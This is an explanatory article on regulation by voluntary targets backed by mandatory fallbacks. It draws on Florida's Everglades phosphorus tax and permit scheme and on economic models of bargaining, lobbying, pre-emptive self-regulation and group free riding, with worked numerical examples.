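# Voluntary targets backed by a mandatory fallback

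## What these designs are and what they consist of

Under a voluntary target backed by a mandatory fallback, a government holds back a compulsory measure, such as a rule, tax or restriction, as long as firms or citizens reach a stated result by their own means. If they miss the target, the measure takes effect. Economists have studied this arrangement mainly as a way to control pollution. It is now also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because many of their safety commitments are still voluntary. The threat of a compulsory measure may not help if firms doubt that the government will impose it, or if officials set the target so low that almost anyone can meet it.

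Florida has a working example, and it is messier than the definition.

### Florida's tax on sugarcane land

The Everglades Agricultural Area is drained marsh south of Lake Okeechobee, nearly all of it planted with sugarcane. Phosphorus in the water that farms pump off their fields disrupted the nutrient-poor wetlands downstream, and in 1988 the federal government sued the South Florida Water Management District, the state agency that runs the canals. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2013), the state side admitted liability after three years and agreed, among other things, to a programme to cut the farms' phosphorus by 25 percent. The Everglades Forever Act of 1994 put the agreement into state law and added a charge on farming in the area, the Everglades Agricultural Privilege Tax.

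Under the Act, as published by the Florida Senate, farms paid a yearly charge per acre that rose in steps from $24.89 in 1994 to $35 from 2006. For each percentage point by which the whole area's phosphorus cut exceeded 25 percent, the charge fell by 33 cents an acre at first and by 65 cents from 2006, to a minimum of $24.89. At the later rates, a cut of 30 percent saved a farmer $3.25 an acre, and a cut of 41 percent reduced the charge to the minimum. Unused credit carried forward to later years. The mandatory fallback was the full rate, which cost a farmer at most about $10 an acre more than the minimum charge.

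Only part of the cut was voluntary. *Nutrient Source Control Programs in the Southern Everglades* (Wang, Sarley and colleagues, 2022), the water district's own account, describes the first 25 percent as a duty that the farms hold jointly under their permits, alongside compulsory plans for managing fertiliser, sediment and drainage. No law required cuts beyond 25 percent, and the tax credit rewarded those further cuts. Florida therefore had two designs that used the same measurements. The permit scheme starts from a duty rather than a voluntary target, but it has all the same parts.

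| Part | What it is | Tax credit, 1994–2013 | Farm permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The result asked for | A phosphorus cut beyond 25 percent | A cut of at least 25 percent |
| Indicator | The number that stands for the result | Phosphorus leaving the whole area, compared with 1980s farming under the same rain | The same |
| Measurer | Whoever produces the number | The water district | The water district |
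| Deadline | When the number counts | 30 April each year | 30 April each year |
| Trigger | The test that brings in the fallback | A formula in the Act | Three years running over the target load, or one year over a higher limit |
| Fallback | What follows a miss | The full tax rate | Farm-by-farm assessment, with new demands on the heaviest polluters |
| Who must meet it | Each actor or the group | The group, with an exit for single landowners | The group, then each farm |

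The indicator adjusts for rainfall because wet years wash more phosphorus off the land than dry ones. The district estimates how much phosphorus the farms of the 1980s would have released under the current year's rain, then compares the measured load with that estimate. In the year to April 2018, with 68 inches of rain, the farms released 298 metric tons, which counted as a 66 percent reduction. In the dry year to April 2007, they released about half as much, 150 tons, but this counted as an 18 percent reduction.

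That 18 percent fell short of the target but had no consequence under the permits, because the trigger allows for chance variation. The district sets the target load at a level that farms performing exactly to standard would exceed by chance in about half of all years, so one overshoot is weak evidence of poor performance. Three in a row would happen by chance one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The trigger therefore requires either three consecutive overshoots or a single year above the limit load.

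Both schemes set one target for the whole group, so one member's miss can trigger the fallback for everyone, and each member has some reason to leave the work to the others. Yoder, Roy Chowdhury and Hauck (2020), in *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades*, followed 166 of the area's small drainage basins over 22 years. Wet-season phosphorus per acre trended down in 80 of them and up in 23, while the area as a whole stayed in compliance throughout. Under the Act, however, a landowner who could prove a large enough cut on a single parcel (30 percent in the early years, 45 percent by the end) paid only the minimum, regardless of how the group did.

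Meeting the target also doesn't mean that the Everglades have been cleaned up. Compliance is measured by the agreed indicator, and the South Florida Water Management District (2026) reported a 65 percent cut for the year to April 2026. But Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*, from the same spring, found that none of the treatment wetlands that clean the water before it reaches the Everglades had fully met their own two-part phosphorus standard the year before.

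### How firmly the fallback is fixed

An automatic fallback is already in law and takes effect when measurement shows that the target was missed, without a new political decision. The Florida credit worked this way. The Act describes the yearly calculation as "ministerial", a legal term for a task that leaves the official no choice about the outcome.

With a discretionary fallback, an official or a legislature must still decide to impose the measure after the miss. Many real cases fall between automatic and discretionary, including the C-139 basin, an area of mostly cattle pasture next to the sugarcane. Landowners there had only to keep phosphorus from rising above its historic level, and they failed from 2003 through 2006. The rule already provided for tighter requirements after repeated misses, and then for an amendment of the rule itself, but someone had to write the amendment, which came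 in 2010. Wang and colleagues report that the basin complied every year from then to 2021.

Whether a fallback is automatic or discretionary affects its credibility, meaning how likely the actors think it is that a missed target will bring the fallback into force. A firm facing an automatic fallback has to predict whether the measured result will meet the target. If the fallback is discretionary, the firm must also predict future politics, which it may be able to influence. A legislature can still repeal an automatic fallback or let it lapse. Florida's credit ended with the tax bills of November 2013, and the schedule that legislators adopted that year charges a flat $25 an acre through 2026, regardless of phosphorus levels.

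In the weakest form, a minister hints that a law may follow if an industry doesn't improve, usually without setting a numerical target or a deadline, or saying who will judge the result. Firms sometimes respond anyway, trying to prevent or weaken the law by acting before it exists, which economists call pre-emptive self-regulation. These firms want to do just enough to make the law look unnecessary, which may be much less than the law would have required.

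### Neighbouring arrangements

Plain pledges and plain mandates can resemble these designs. A plain pledge has a target and perhaps a yearly report, but missing the target has no consequence beyond embarrassment. A plain mandate compels everyone from the first day, so there is no voluntary stage.

A safe harbour protects those who follow a stated standard from a legal liability that already exists, whereas with a voluntary target the compulsory measure has not yet taken effect. The two can coexist. Under the Everglades Forever Act, farms that complied with their permits and paid their taxes were protected from most further water-quality demands until the end of 2006.

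Britain's code for the boards of listed companies takes a "comply or explain" approach. Companies must either follow the code's provisions or publish their reasons for departing from them. A good explanation is a legitimate outcome under the code, but it would not exempt anyone from a mandatory fallback, at least not an automatic one.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor in the study of regulation is *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If that fails, it warns, then fines, then prosecutes, and at the tip it revokes the firm's licence. They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct command at the top. The threat of heavy sanctions is supposed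 to make the gentler methods work, so the regulator should seldom have to impose them.

In *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, Yuval Feldman, a legal scholar who studies how people respond to law, objects that step-by-step escalation depends on knowing who will cooperate, and that regulators mostly lack this information or have misleading information. He also cites laboratory work in which 25 to 62 percent of participants cooperated conditionally, contributing more when others did. Such people may stop cooperating once they see, or merely suspect, that others are cheating.

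Political scientists separately developed a similar idea, the "shadow of hierarchy". The phrase comes from the work of Fritz Scharpf and Renate Mayntz in Germany in the 1990s and describes bargaining under the threat of state action. The parties negotiate freely, but they all know the state can impose a settlement if they fail, and this changes what they will agree to. The Everglades deal fits this description fairly well. Yoder and colleagues recount that federal, state and farm representatives negotiated the phosphorus cap under pressure from a federal lawsuit.

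Economists then gave the idea a precise form. *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) describes a proposal by Kathleen Segerson and JunJie Wu for a watershed where monitoring individual polluters is too expensive. The farms share a target for pollution in the water. They pay nothing while they meet it, but if they miss it, every farm faces a tax on the pollution in that water. Suter and colleagues knew of no programme in operation that worked purely this way. They mention the Florida tax only in a footnote, as an example of regulation based on measured pollution in the water. That seems fair, because Florida's farmers paid at least $24.89 an acre however much they reduced pollution.

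### The case for and the case against

Supporters first point to flexibility, since a target lets the people who know the site choose the method. Even Florida's compulsory plans let a farm choose whether to hold back half an inch, an inch, or an inch and a half of rain before pumping. Vegetable growers typically picked half an inch because their crops need drier soil than cane does. Farm managers told researchers that this freedom was one reason they took part.

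The second advantage is lower cost. Suter and colleagues argue that if polluters meet the target voluntarily, the regulator avoids the expense of running the tax and gathering the information needed to set its rate. But someone must still measure pollution. In Florida, the district samples water at every boundary structure of the farm area, and it audited field sampling 39 times in one recent year.

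It is plausible that negotiated targets take effect faster than mandatory rules, but this is harder to document. A negotiated target can start once the parties agree, while a contested rule can spend years in court. In 2011 a federal judge noted that litigation over Everglades water quality had been going on for 23 years.

Critics worry first about delay. The rule is not in force during a trial period for voluntary action, so an industry can gain from postponing it even if it expects the rule to be imposed eventually. The shelter in the Florida law lasted twelve years.

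Targets can also be weak, because industry usually helps to choose them and has every reason to choose ones it can already reach. Melodie Naja, chief scientist of the Everglades Foundation, a conservation group, told WLRN (2016), Miami's public radio station, that the 68 percent cut in the first compliance year was surprisingly high, because new farm practices normally take several years to affect the water. The baseline could have been flawed or the target too easy, and her remark doesn't settle which. The tax looks weak either way. From 1994 to 1997 the full rate and the floor were the same, so farmers banked their credits. Under the Act's formula, the district's yearly results imply that the farms as a group should never have owed more than the floor, even after the 18 percent year.

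### Compared with what?

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Whether the same record looks like a success or a failure can depend on whether the design is compared with an immediate mandate or with no rule at all.

From 1996 to 2012, when good results could earn a tax credit, the Florida farms' average yearly cut was about 53 percent. Over the next nine years, when good results earned nothing, it was about 57 percent. The credit therefore probably added little to the effect of the permits, although farmers may have kept using practices they had adopted to earn it. The whole package looks much better when compared with having no rule at all. American policy has left farm runoff almost entirely to voluntary programmes with no threat attached, and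 Suter and colleagues found little evidence that those programmes had improved water quality.

The comparison with a mandate is harder because nobody tried the mandate. The comparison should be with a realistic one, which would have arrived after some delay, with limits shaped by industry lobbying and only as many inspections as the district could afford. If the rule would have passed promptly and been enforced, a voluntary stage has to achieve enough to make up for the time it takes. Even a soft target backed by a modest tax may be a gain if the legislature would never have passed the rule.

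## When one firm will meet the target

The simplest case has one regulator and one firm, or an industry that acts as one firm, with no free riding among its members. The firm wants to avoid the mandatory fallback, and the regulator would like the target met without having to get a law passed. The agreement they reach depends on what each expects to happen if the talks fail.

Economists usually start from a model by Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) sets it out for a polluting firm, but later modellers cite their journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, the regulator and the firm bargain over a level of effort, such as tons of pollution cut. If they agree, the firm makes that effort and the regulator seeks no law. If they don't, a mandate follows with probability p, and otherwise the firm carries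 on as before. Both sides know p, which measures the credibility of the fallback.

The firm compares a certain cost with a gamble. It will accept a target if

cost of meeting the target ≤ p × cost of the mandate.

The regulator likewise compares the net benefit of the target with p times the net benefit of the mandate. Any target that passes both tests is a possible agreement, and Segerson and Miceli show that at least one always exists when there is one firm.

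Under the firm's test, a Florida farmer would not have spent more than about $10 an acre on extra phosphorus control, even if the fallback had been certain to apply, because missing the target cost no more than that.

In this model, unlike in Florida, the fallback follows a failure to agree rather than a missed target, and the firm keeps any promise it signs. The regulator and the firm also negotiate the target. Segerson and Wu (2006) contrast this with a regulator who sets a target and then looks for participants. A regulator who can announce a target and refuse to discuss it has all the bargaining power in this model.

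### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Voluntary effort a costs the firm a²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The mandate requires effort of 10 and costs k = 1.44 times as much as the same voluntary effort (72 instead of 50), because it prescribes methods and adds paperwork. If missing the target triggers the mandate with probability p, the firm accepts any target up to 10√(pk), the point where voluntary effort costs as much as the mandate is expected to.

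The regulator's limit depends on what effort is worth to the public. If each unit is worth 10, the best voluntary effort is 10, because one more unit would cost more than it is worth. The mandate gives a net benefit of 100 − 72 = 28, and the regulator accepts any target that gives a net benefit of at least 28p.

| Chance of a mandate (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Result with equal bargaining power | Most the firm accepts | Expected effort without an agreement (10p) |
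|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

The middle column uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for choosing the target that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

The firm's ceiling is above the expected effort in every row, and above the mandate itself when the mandate is certain, for two reasons. Voluntary effort is cheaper, so the firm can do 12 for what 10 would cost under the mandate. The firm also prefers steady moderate effort to a gamble between nothing and 10, because the last few units cost the most. Even if voluntary and mandated effort cost the same (k = 1), it would accept 7.1 at even odds. This second reason depends on the shape of the cost curve. If every unit cost the same, the ceiling would fall in proportion to p, and a doubtful threat would achieve much less than it does in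 the table.

Most of the range lies below the ceiling, however, and bargaining power decides where in the range the agreement falls. At even odds, the agreed effort is 1.5 if the firm can dictate terms and 8.5 if the regulator can. With equal power it is 5, the same as the expected effort with no agreement, but it costs the firm 12.5 instead of an expected 36. In this example, an equal bargain produces more effort than would be expected without an agreement when the threat is weak, and less when the threat is strong.

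Whether the public does better under the agreement depends on whether one counts costs as well as pollution. The agreement's net benefit is never lower than that of the gamble it replaces, because the regulator would refuse it otherwise, but it can be much lower than the mandate's. At p = 0.25, a firm with all the power makes an effort of 0.7 for a net benefit of 7, whereas the mandate would have given 28. Someone who cares only about pollution will object to every target below 10, even though a voluntary 6 (net benefit 42) should be preferred to a mandated 10 once costs are counted.

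Segerson and Miceli find more generally that a higher p usually raises the agreed effort, and that a high enough p makes the ideal level possible, though not guaranteed. In the example, the firm will accept the ideal effort of 10 once p passes about 0.69, but a regulator who bargains badly will still get less.

In *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, another game-theory paper, the state has more bargaining power if it is patient and its negotiating costs are low. The paper's conclusion is also more pessimistic, since emissions always end up above the efficient level when the parties can choose any level of emissions. In the example, emissions also end up above the efficient level if k = 1 and the mandate is not certain.

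Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, adds that firms have no reason to hurry, because they benefit from every month without a rule. In his account, the pressure to settle comes from the risk that someone else, such as an opposition party, will start the legislative process and end the chance of a deal. A regulator is in a weak bargaining position if it is the only possible source of a law and wants to announce an agreement soon.

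### When the firm can lobby and break its word

Segerson and Miceli take p as given, but Matthieu Glachant, a French environmental economist, derives the threat from politics. In his *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete over whether a law passes, and an agreement that improves welfare always emerges. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004), he turns to how strict the law will be and whether the firm will keep its promise.

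In the 2004 model the regulator can always get a law, but the legislator who writes it weighs public welfare against campaign contributions. Glachant gives voluntary effort no cost advantage, because assuming one would make it too easy to show that agreements are better, so k is now 1 in the running example. If the legislator puts a weight of 0.6 on welfare and 0.4 on contributions, the law requires effort of 6 instead of 10, and the firm pays contributions of 12 to get this lower requirement. The law costs the firm 30, with 18 for the effort and 12 for the lobbying.

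The firm would accept a voluntary target of up to 7.7 to avoid a cost of 30. The regulator expects only 6 from the legislature, so it gains from anything higher. Any target between 6 and 7.7 therefore suits both sides, and is higher than the law would set but lower than the ideal of 10. This result depends on lobbying being expensive, because a firm that could weaken the law for free would never offer more than 6.

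So far the firm has kept its word, but Glachant observes that almost no real agreements are legally binding. If the firm breaks one, all the regulator can do is go to the legislature, and the law arrives later than it would have otherwise. The firm discounts that future cost by a factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient firm. It keeps its promise only if

cost of meeting the target ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying).

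With δ = 0.9, the firm in the example meets targets that cost it up to 27, which means effort of up to 7.3. With δ = 0.5, it meets targets only up to an effort of 5.5, which is less than the law would require, so the regulator should legislate straight away.

The firm will *sign* anything, though. Suppose the regulator proposes a target of 10, which would cost 50. A firm with δ = 0.9 can sign, do nothing and face a law whose present cost is 27 instead of 30. This gain of 3 from the delay is what critics of voluntary stages worry about. The regulator therefore can't infer from the signature whether the firm means to comply.

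The regulator also doesn't know how patient the firm is. It can choose a low target that even an impatient firm would meet, or a higher one and accept some risk of a breach. Glachant finds that worthwhile agreements are more likely when the legislature is very open to lobbying and when the regulator has less reason to fear a breach. A strict legislature's law is a better alternative to the agreement, but also a heavier punishment for breaking it. The agreement's advantage over the law is largest when lobbying has a moderate influence.

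An automatic fallback would change part of this calculation. The firm could not lobby over the content of the law after a miss, because the law would already exist. But it could have lobbied when the legislature wrote the fallback, and it could still lobby for repeal.

### When the government strikes the bargain for itself

In Glachant's models, the regulator wants what is best for the public, while lobbying distorts the legislature. Hansen assumes nearly the opposite, and under that assumption an agreement can leave the public worse off.

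His starting point is that the government and the industry can make an agreement without the legislature, whose approval a law would need. They will do so if both prefer the agreement to the law they expect. If the government shares the legislature's priorities, it signs only when the industry can do the work more efficiently than a public agency could, and everyone gains. If their priorities differ, the government can use the agreement to get around the legislature.

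A simplified version of the running example shows how this happens. The legislature is certain to pass a law requiring an effort of 10, which is ideal when each unit is worth 10 to the public, and there is no cost difference. The government values each unit at only 6, so it would prefer an effort of 6 and would accept as little as 2 to avoid the law. Any effort in that range is better for the firm than the law and worse for the public. At an effort of 6, the net benefit measured by the public's values is 42, compared with 50 under the law.

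In Hansen's model, a government that is greener than the legislature can also lower welfare. In return for more environmental effort, it offers the industry relief from a tax the legislature would have imposed, and the public loses revenue that the legislature valued more highly. Such deals can go ahead even when the industry does the work less efficiently.

These results depend on treating the legislature's priorities as the best available measure of the public's. Hansen defends this by arguing that the separation of powers and open debate should restrain special interests. That is reasonable, but so is Glachant's assumption that campaign money sways legislators. Bypassing the legislature is harmful under Hansen's assumption and helpful under Glachant's. Neither model can show which assumption fits a particular country or industry.

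Hansen then considers public criticism. An industry that dislikes a law can attack the politicians who passed it, but can hardly attack an agreement it signed. The government may therefore accept a weak or inefficient deal to avoid the industry's criticism, even if it agrees with the legislature on everything else.

The obvious remedy is to give the legislature a veto over agreements. When differing priorities are the only problem, a veto blocks every agreement that lowers welfare. When criticism also matters, it blocks only some of them, because legislators also benefit from avoiding criticism and may approve an agreement for that reason.

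### When the firm moves first

A firm can also act without waiting for an invitation to negotiate, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation. It acts alone and nobody promises it anything in return, so it has to do enough to change what other people choose to do next.

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, those other people are consumers, who would like stricter pollution rules but find it costly to organise a campaign. When the cost of organising is moderate, firms clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. If organising is very expensive, consumers pose no threat and firms do nothing. If it is very cheap, preventing a campaign may cost firms too much, so they let it go ahead. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that public funding for consumer campaigns could backfire by making firms give up on voluntary effort.

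They also find that, under certain conditions on how lobbying works, when consumers don't campaign for a law, both consumers and firms end up better off than if they had fought, once the cost of the fight is included. Consumers could still campaign, and the firms' early effort raises the total that a campaign would eventually achieve, so if consumers still decline, they must prefer what they already have. The firms' voluntary effort may still be further from the ideal than the law would have been.

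Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, use a similar set-up to question the common view that a stronger threat always produces more voluntary effort. Scaled to the running example, their model has an environmental group that values each unit of effort at 10 and can spend 10 on a campaign for a law requiring 10 units. If the group campaigns, the law passes with probability p. The group stays out if the firm has already made an effort of at least 10 − 1/p, because the expected gain from campaigning no longer exceeds the cost. Any smaller effort is wasted, because the group campaigns anyway.

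- At p = 0.15, the firm can stop the campaign with an effort of 3.3. This costs 5.6, and the expected cost of the law is 7.5, so the firm acts.
- At p = 0.5, stopping the campaign takes an effort of 8 and costs 32. The expected cost of the law is only 25, so the firm does nothing.
- At p = 0.9, it takes an effort of 8.9 and costs 39.5, against an expected 45. The firm acts again.

Voluntary effort therefore rises, drops to zero and then returns as the threat grows. Segerson and Miceli's model has no such gap, because the firm can offer a moderate effort in exchange for a promise. Here nobody can make the firm that promise. The gap shrinks as campaigning becomes more expensive, and disappears if the cost is high enough.

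Lyon and Maxwell also consider a firm that is unsure how easily the group could organise. A cautious firm may then do enough to deter even the best-prepared group, so uncertainty about the threat can raise voluntary effort as well as lower it. They suggest this explains why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s while the federal government rejected mandatory limits.

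The firm may also act first and negotiate afterwards. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, study this sequence and find that early effort can leave the public worse off. In their model, the regulator can raise p by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators, and it works harder at this the more a law would improve on the present situation. If the firm has already cleaned up a little, a law would improve things less, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed.

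Suppose that securing a law with probability p costs the regulator 50p², and that k is again 1. The regulator chooses p = 0.5 if the firm has done nothing, but only p = 0.32 if the firm has already made an effort of 2. That early effort reduces the firm's expected cost without an agreement from 25 to about 17. As a result, the target that a regulator with all the bargaining power can obtain falls from 7.1 to 5.9.

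The same early effort helps when no agreement is possible. The public keeps the two units if the law fails, and the regulator spends less on pursuing the law. Net benefit in the example rises from 12.5 to about 23, although expected effort falls from 5 to about 4.6. The gain comes from lower costs and less risk, so someone interested only in pollution would see no gain.

Fleckinger and Glachant therefore ask whether governments should forbid themselves to make agreements. Their answer depends on the government's bargaining power. A government that bargains weakly gains so little from an agreement that it would do better to rule agreements out, since firms would then clean up early in the hope of avoiding a law. A government that bargains well should keep the option. In practice, a weak regulator may find it as hard to commit to refusing agreements as to negotiate good ones.

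All this depends on the assumption that the regulator's work changes the *chance* of a law. When Fleckinger and Glachant let it change only the strictness of the law, both the harm and the benefit of self-regulation disappear. Their main results still hold when the firm can lobby against the bill.

### When the threat has already failed

Some voluntary programmes begin after the government has tried and failed to legislate. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, take the American climate programmes of 1993 as their example. President Clinton's administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. An alliance of some 1,400 lobby groups opposed the tax, and the White House had withdrawn it by June. In October the administration published a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary schemes that aimed to return greenhouse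 gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, a goal the country missed.

Companies faced no prospect of a tax and joined these schemes for the help the government gave them. The health-products company Johnson & Johnson received case studies, technical advice, software and a telephone hotline. Lyon and Maxwell model such help as a small subsidy for adopting cleaner technology. Their result follows because the regulator in the model proposes a tax first and turns to the subsidy only if the tax fails, which leaves the programme with no fallback.

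The subsidy is weaker than a tax for two reasons. Public money is costly to raise, so the regulator pays firms less than the damage their pollution causes, and too few of them adopt the technology. A subsidy also goes only to firms that stay in business, whereas a tax drives out those whose pollution does more harm than their profits are worth. Politics weakens the tax too, because the regulator proposes a low rate to reduce opposition. If raising public money cost nothing and no one opposed the tax, it would still do more good than the subsidy. When the tax isn't feasible, the voluntary programme may still be better than nothing.

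The prospect of a programme can also make the tax harder to pass. Firms that expect a subsidy if the tax fails will lose that subsidy if it passes, which gives them another reason to oppose it. In the model, the chance of passing the tax falls as the industry's losses from it rise.

Lyon and Maxwell's account of the 1990s also complicates the evidence for pre-emption. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no rule required it. Maxwell and colleagues attributed the fall to a growing threat of regulation, and they found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. But companies also had to start publishing their releases in 1987, and several large emitters made cuts because they were embarrassed by the figures. When Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency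 about the origins of its voluntary programmes, none mentioned regulatory threats as important. The officials were explaining why the programmes existed, not why each factory cut its releases, so both accounts may be partly right. But a drop in pollution under a possible threat is weak evidence that the threat caused it.

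## Why groups can miss a target that suits every member

A single firm that prefers the voluntary target to the fallback will meet the target. A group may miss the target even if every member prefers it, because no member can meet it alone and each has to guess what the others will do.

Segerson and Wu model this problem in *Nonpoint pollution control* (2006) for their proposed tax on farms that share a river. If the farms meet the target, they face the same offer in the next period. If they miss it, the regulator studies their costs and imposes a permanent tax, which every farm pays on the total pollution in the river.

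Taxing each farm on everyone's pollution gives it the right incentive, though it may seem unfair. At a rate of 10 per unit, a farm that cuts its own runoff by one unit lowers its bill by 10, just as it would under a tax on its own runoff alone. Each farm therefore keeps cutting until another unit would cost more than 10. The regulator sets the rate so that these cuts add up to the target, which the group then meets at the lowest total cost.

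Such a tax would work without a voluntary stage, but the voluntary stage saves the regulator the expense of studying every farm's costs. Segerson and Wu assume the threat is credible, meaning the study is cheap enough that the regulator would carry it out. In their model, the regulator renews the threat every period, because farms that had passed a one-off test would have no reason to keep up the work.

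### How much the fallback must cost

A tax that works well once it is in force can still give farms no reason to meet the target voluntarily. If the regulator taxes only pollution above the target, farms will respond to the tax by cutting just enough to reach the target, and they will owe nothing. Missing the voluntary target therefore lets them avoid one period of cuts, and afterwards they make only the cuts they would have had to make anyway. To prevent this, the regulator must start the tax at a pollution level below the target, so that once the tax is in force, farms owe something even when they meet the target.

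Suter and colleagues work out how far below in a version where all the firms are identical and the tax lasts for a fixed number of periods, after which the group gets another chance. Their condition is

C(a*) ≤ Kτ(Xs − X̄), where

- a* is one firm's equal share of the cut, and C(a*) is what that share costs it per period;
- K is the number of periods the tax lasts;
- τ is the tax rate per unit of total pollution;
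- Xs is the target for total pollution;
- X̄ is the lower level from which the regulator counts the tax.

The condition comes from comparing costs over the voluntary period and the K tax periods that would follow a miss. A firm in a group that meets the target pays for its share every time, or (K + 1) × C(a*) in all. If the group misses, the firm pays nothing in the voluntary period. In each tax period it then pays C(a*) for the same cut, plus a tax of τ(Xs − X̄), since total pollution is now at the target. Meeting the target is at least as good if

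(K + 1) × C(a*) ≤ K × [C(a*) + τ(Xs − X̄)].

Subtracting K × C(a*) from both sides gives the condition above. The tax that follows a miss must cost the firm at least as much as the firm saves by skipping one period's work.

As an invented example, suppose six firms each emit 10 units and the target is a total of 30. Cutting a units costs a firm a², so an equal share of the cut, 5 units, costs 25. The tax lasts one period, and its rate is 10, the cost of one more unit to a firm that has already cut 5. The condition becomes 25 ≤ 10 × (30 − X̄), so X̄ must be 27.5 or lower. At 27.5, a firm owes 25 in tax after a miss, which cancels the 25 it saved by not cutting.

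The gap can be smaller if the tax lasts longer. With a five-period tax, X̄ could be as high as 29.5. With Segerson and Wu's permanent tax and an interest rate of 5 percent, it could be about 29.9. When farms differ, X̄ has to be low enough to persuade the farm with the highest costs. Segerson and Wu add that an equivalent cut in the subsidies farmers already receive would have the same effect as a tax.

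### When nobody acts

Suppose the regulator sets X̄ at 25, well below the limit. If all six firms do their share, each pays 25 in the first period and 25 in the second. If they miss the target, each pays nothing in the first period and 75 in the second, of which 50 is tax. Each firm therefore saves 25 if the group meets the target.

But if each of the six firms expects the other five to do nothing, none of them will cut emissions. The other five will emit 50 in total, so even a firm that shut down completely could not bring the group down to the target of 30. It would bear the cost of its cuts and still face the tax. The group therefore misses a target that all six would have preferred to meet.

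Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. Segerson and Wu point out that no farm is worse off when the group meets the target and at least one is better off, so all the farms should favour that outcome. The group can still miss the target, however. Suter and colleagues note that a firm may do best to cut nothing if it thinks another might make a mistake.

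In the example, doing its share costs a firm 25 for certain but saves it 50 in tax only if the other five firms do theirs. This is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all five do so is at least one half. If the five decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to act. In a group of 20 with the same cost and tax per firm, each of the other 19 must be about 96 percent likely to act. With X̄ at 27.5 instead of 25, any doubt stops a firm from acting.

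The bad equilibrium disappears if one firm is able and willing to meet the target alone, but this requires a small group, a lenient target and a heavy tax. A more practical remedy may be to let the firms talk. A promise to do one's share is believable here, because a firm that expects the others to keep their promises loses by breaking its own. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the chance to communicate and the severity of the tax were both critical to the outcome in laboratory experiments.

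### Making the fallback harsher

The regulator can make the tax heavier by counting it from a lower level. If X̄ is 10, a miss costs each firm 200 in tax, and doing its share is worthwhile even if the chance that all five others act is only one in eight, which means each is about 66 percent likely to act. "Nobody acts" is still an equilibrium, because a single firm can't bring the total below 50. If nobody does act, the heavier tax makes the failure more expensive.

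A harsher fallback also allows free riding, in which some members leave the work to others and share the benefit. With X̄ at 25, five firms could cut 6 units each while the sixth cuts nothing. Each of the five pays 36 a period, or 72 over two periods, which is less than the 75 it would pay after a miss, so they keep cutting and the sixth has no reason to help. The group meets the target, but at a total cost of 180 a period instead of 150, because the last units that each of the five cuts are the most expensive.

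| Tax counted from (X̄) | Tax per firm after a miss | Most a firm would cut to prevent a miss | Fewest firms that could do all the work | Total cost per period if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 25 | 5.0 | 6 | 150 |
| 25 | 50 | 6.1 | 5 | 180 |
| 20 | 100 | 7.9 | 4 | 225 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 (everything) | 3 | 300 |

With identical firms, the regulator can rule out unequal sharing by setting X̄ at exactly 27.5, but this works only if the firms have no doubts about one another. Segerson and Wu prove that when farms differ, no setting can both make the lowest-cost division of the work an equilibrium and rule out free riding. A tax high enough to persuade the farm with the highest costs to do its share gives the other farms more to lose, so they are willing to do more than their share, which lets another farm do less.

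### Making the penalty depend on the size of the miss

When no firm is cutting, none has a reason to start, because a firm gains nothing from a cut that leaves the group short of the target. Two remedies change this by making every unit of reduction benefit the firm, even when the group misses the target.

Segerson and Wu's remedy is a retroactive tax. If the group misses the target, the tax also covers the period in which it missed, and the regulator can charge it on all emissions above the target. In the example, if no firm acts, total emissions are 60, and each firm owes 10 × 30 = 300 for that period. A firm that cuts 5 units while the others do nothing lowers its own bill by 50 at a cost of 25, so it makes the cut whatever it expects from the others. Free riding also becomes unprofitable. A firm that cuts 4 units instead of 5 saves 9 but owes a tax of 10. No other firm will make up the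 missing unit, because that would cost 11 and save only 10. In the only equilibrium, every firm cuts an equal share.

The disadvantage is that the voluntary stage is then barely voluntary. Segerson and Wu acknowledge that, for the farmers, the threat is equivalent to having the tax from the start, and the remaining advantage is that the regulator needs less information. Suter and colleagues object that a retroactive tax would lose much of the political appeal of a voluntary policy. It would also be hard to collect if a long time had passed and many firms had entered or left the market.

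The proposed alternative is a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The tax applies only to later periods, and the regulator charges it on the amount above a level, X̄, that depends on how badly the group missed the target. If the group exceeds the target by some amount, X̄ drops below the target by φ times that amount, where φ is a number the regulator chooses in advance. Once the firms are back on target, each one's total tax bill is K × τ × φ × the original excess.

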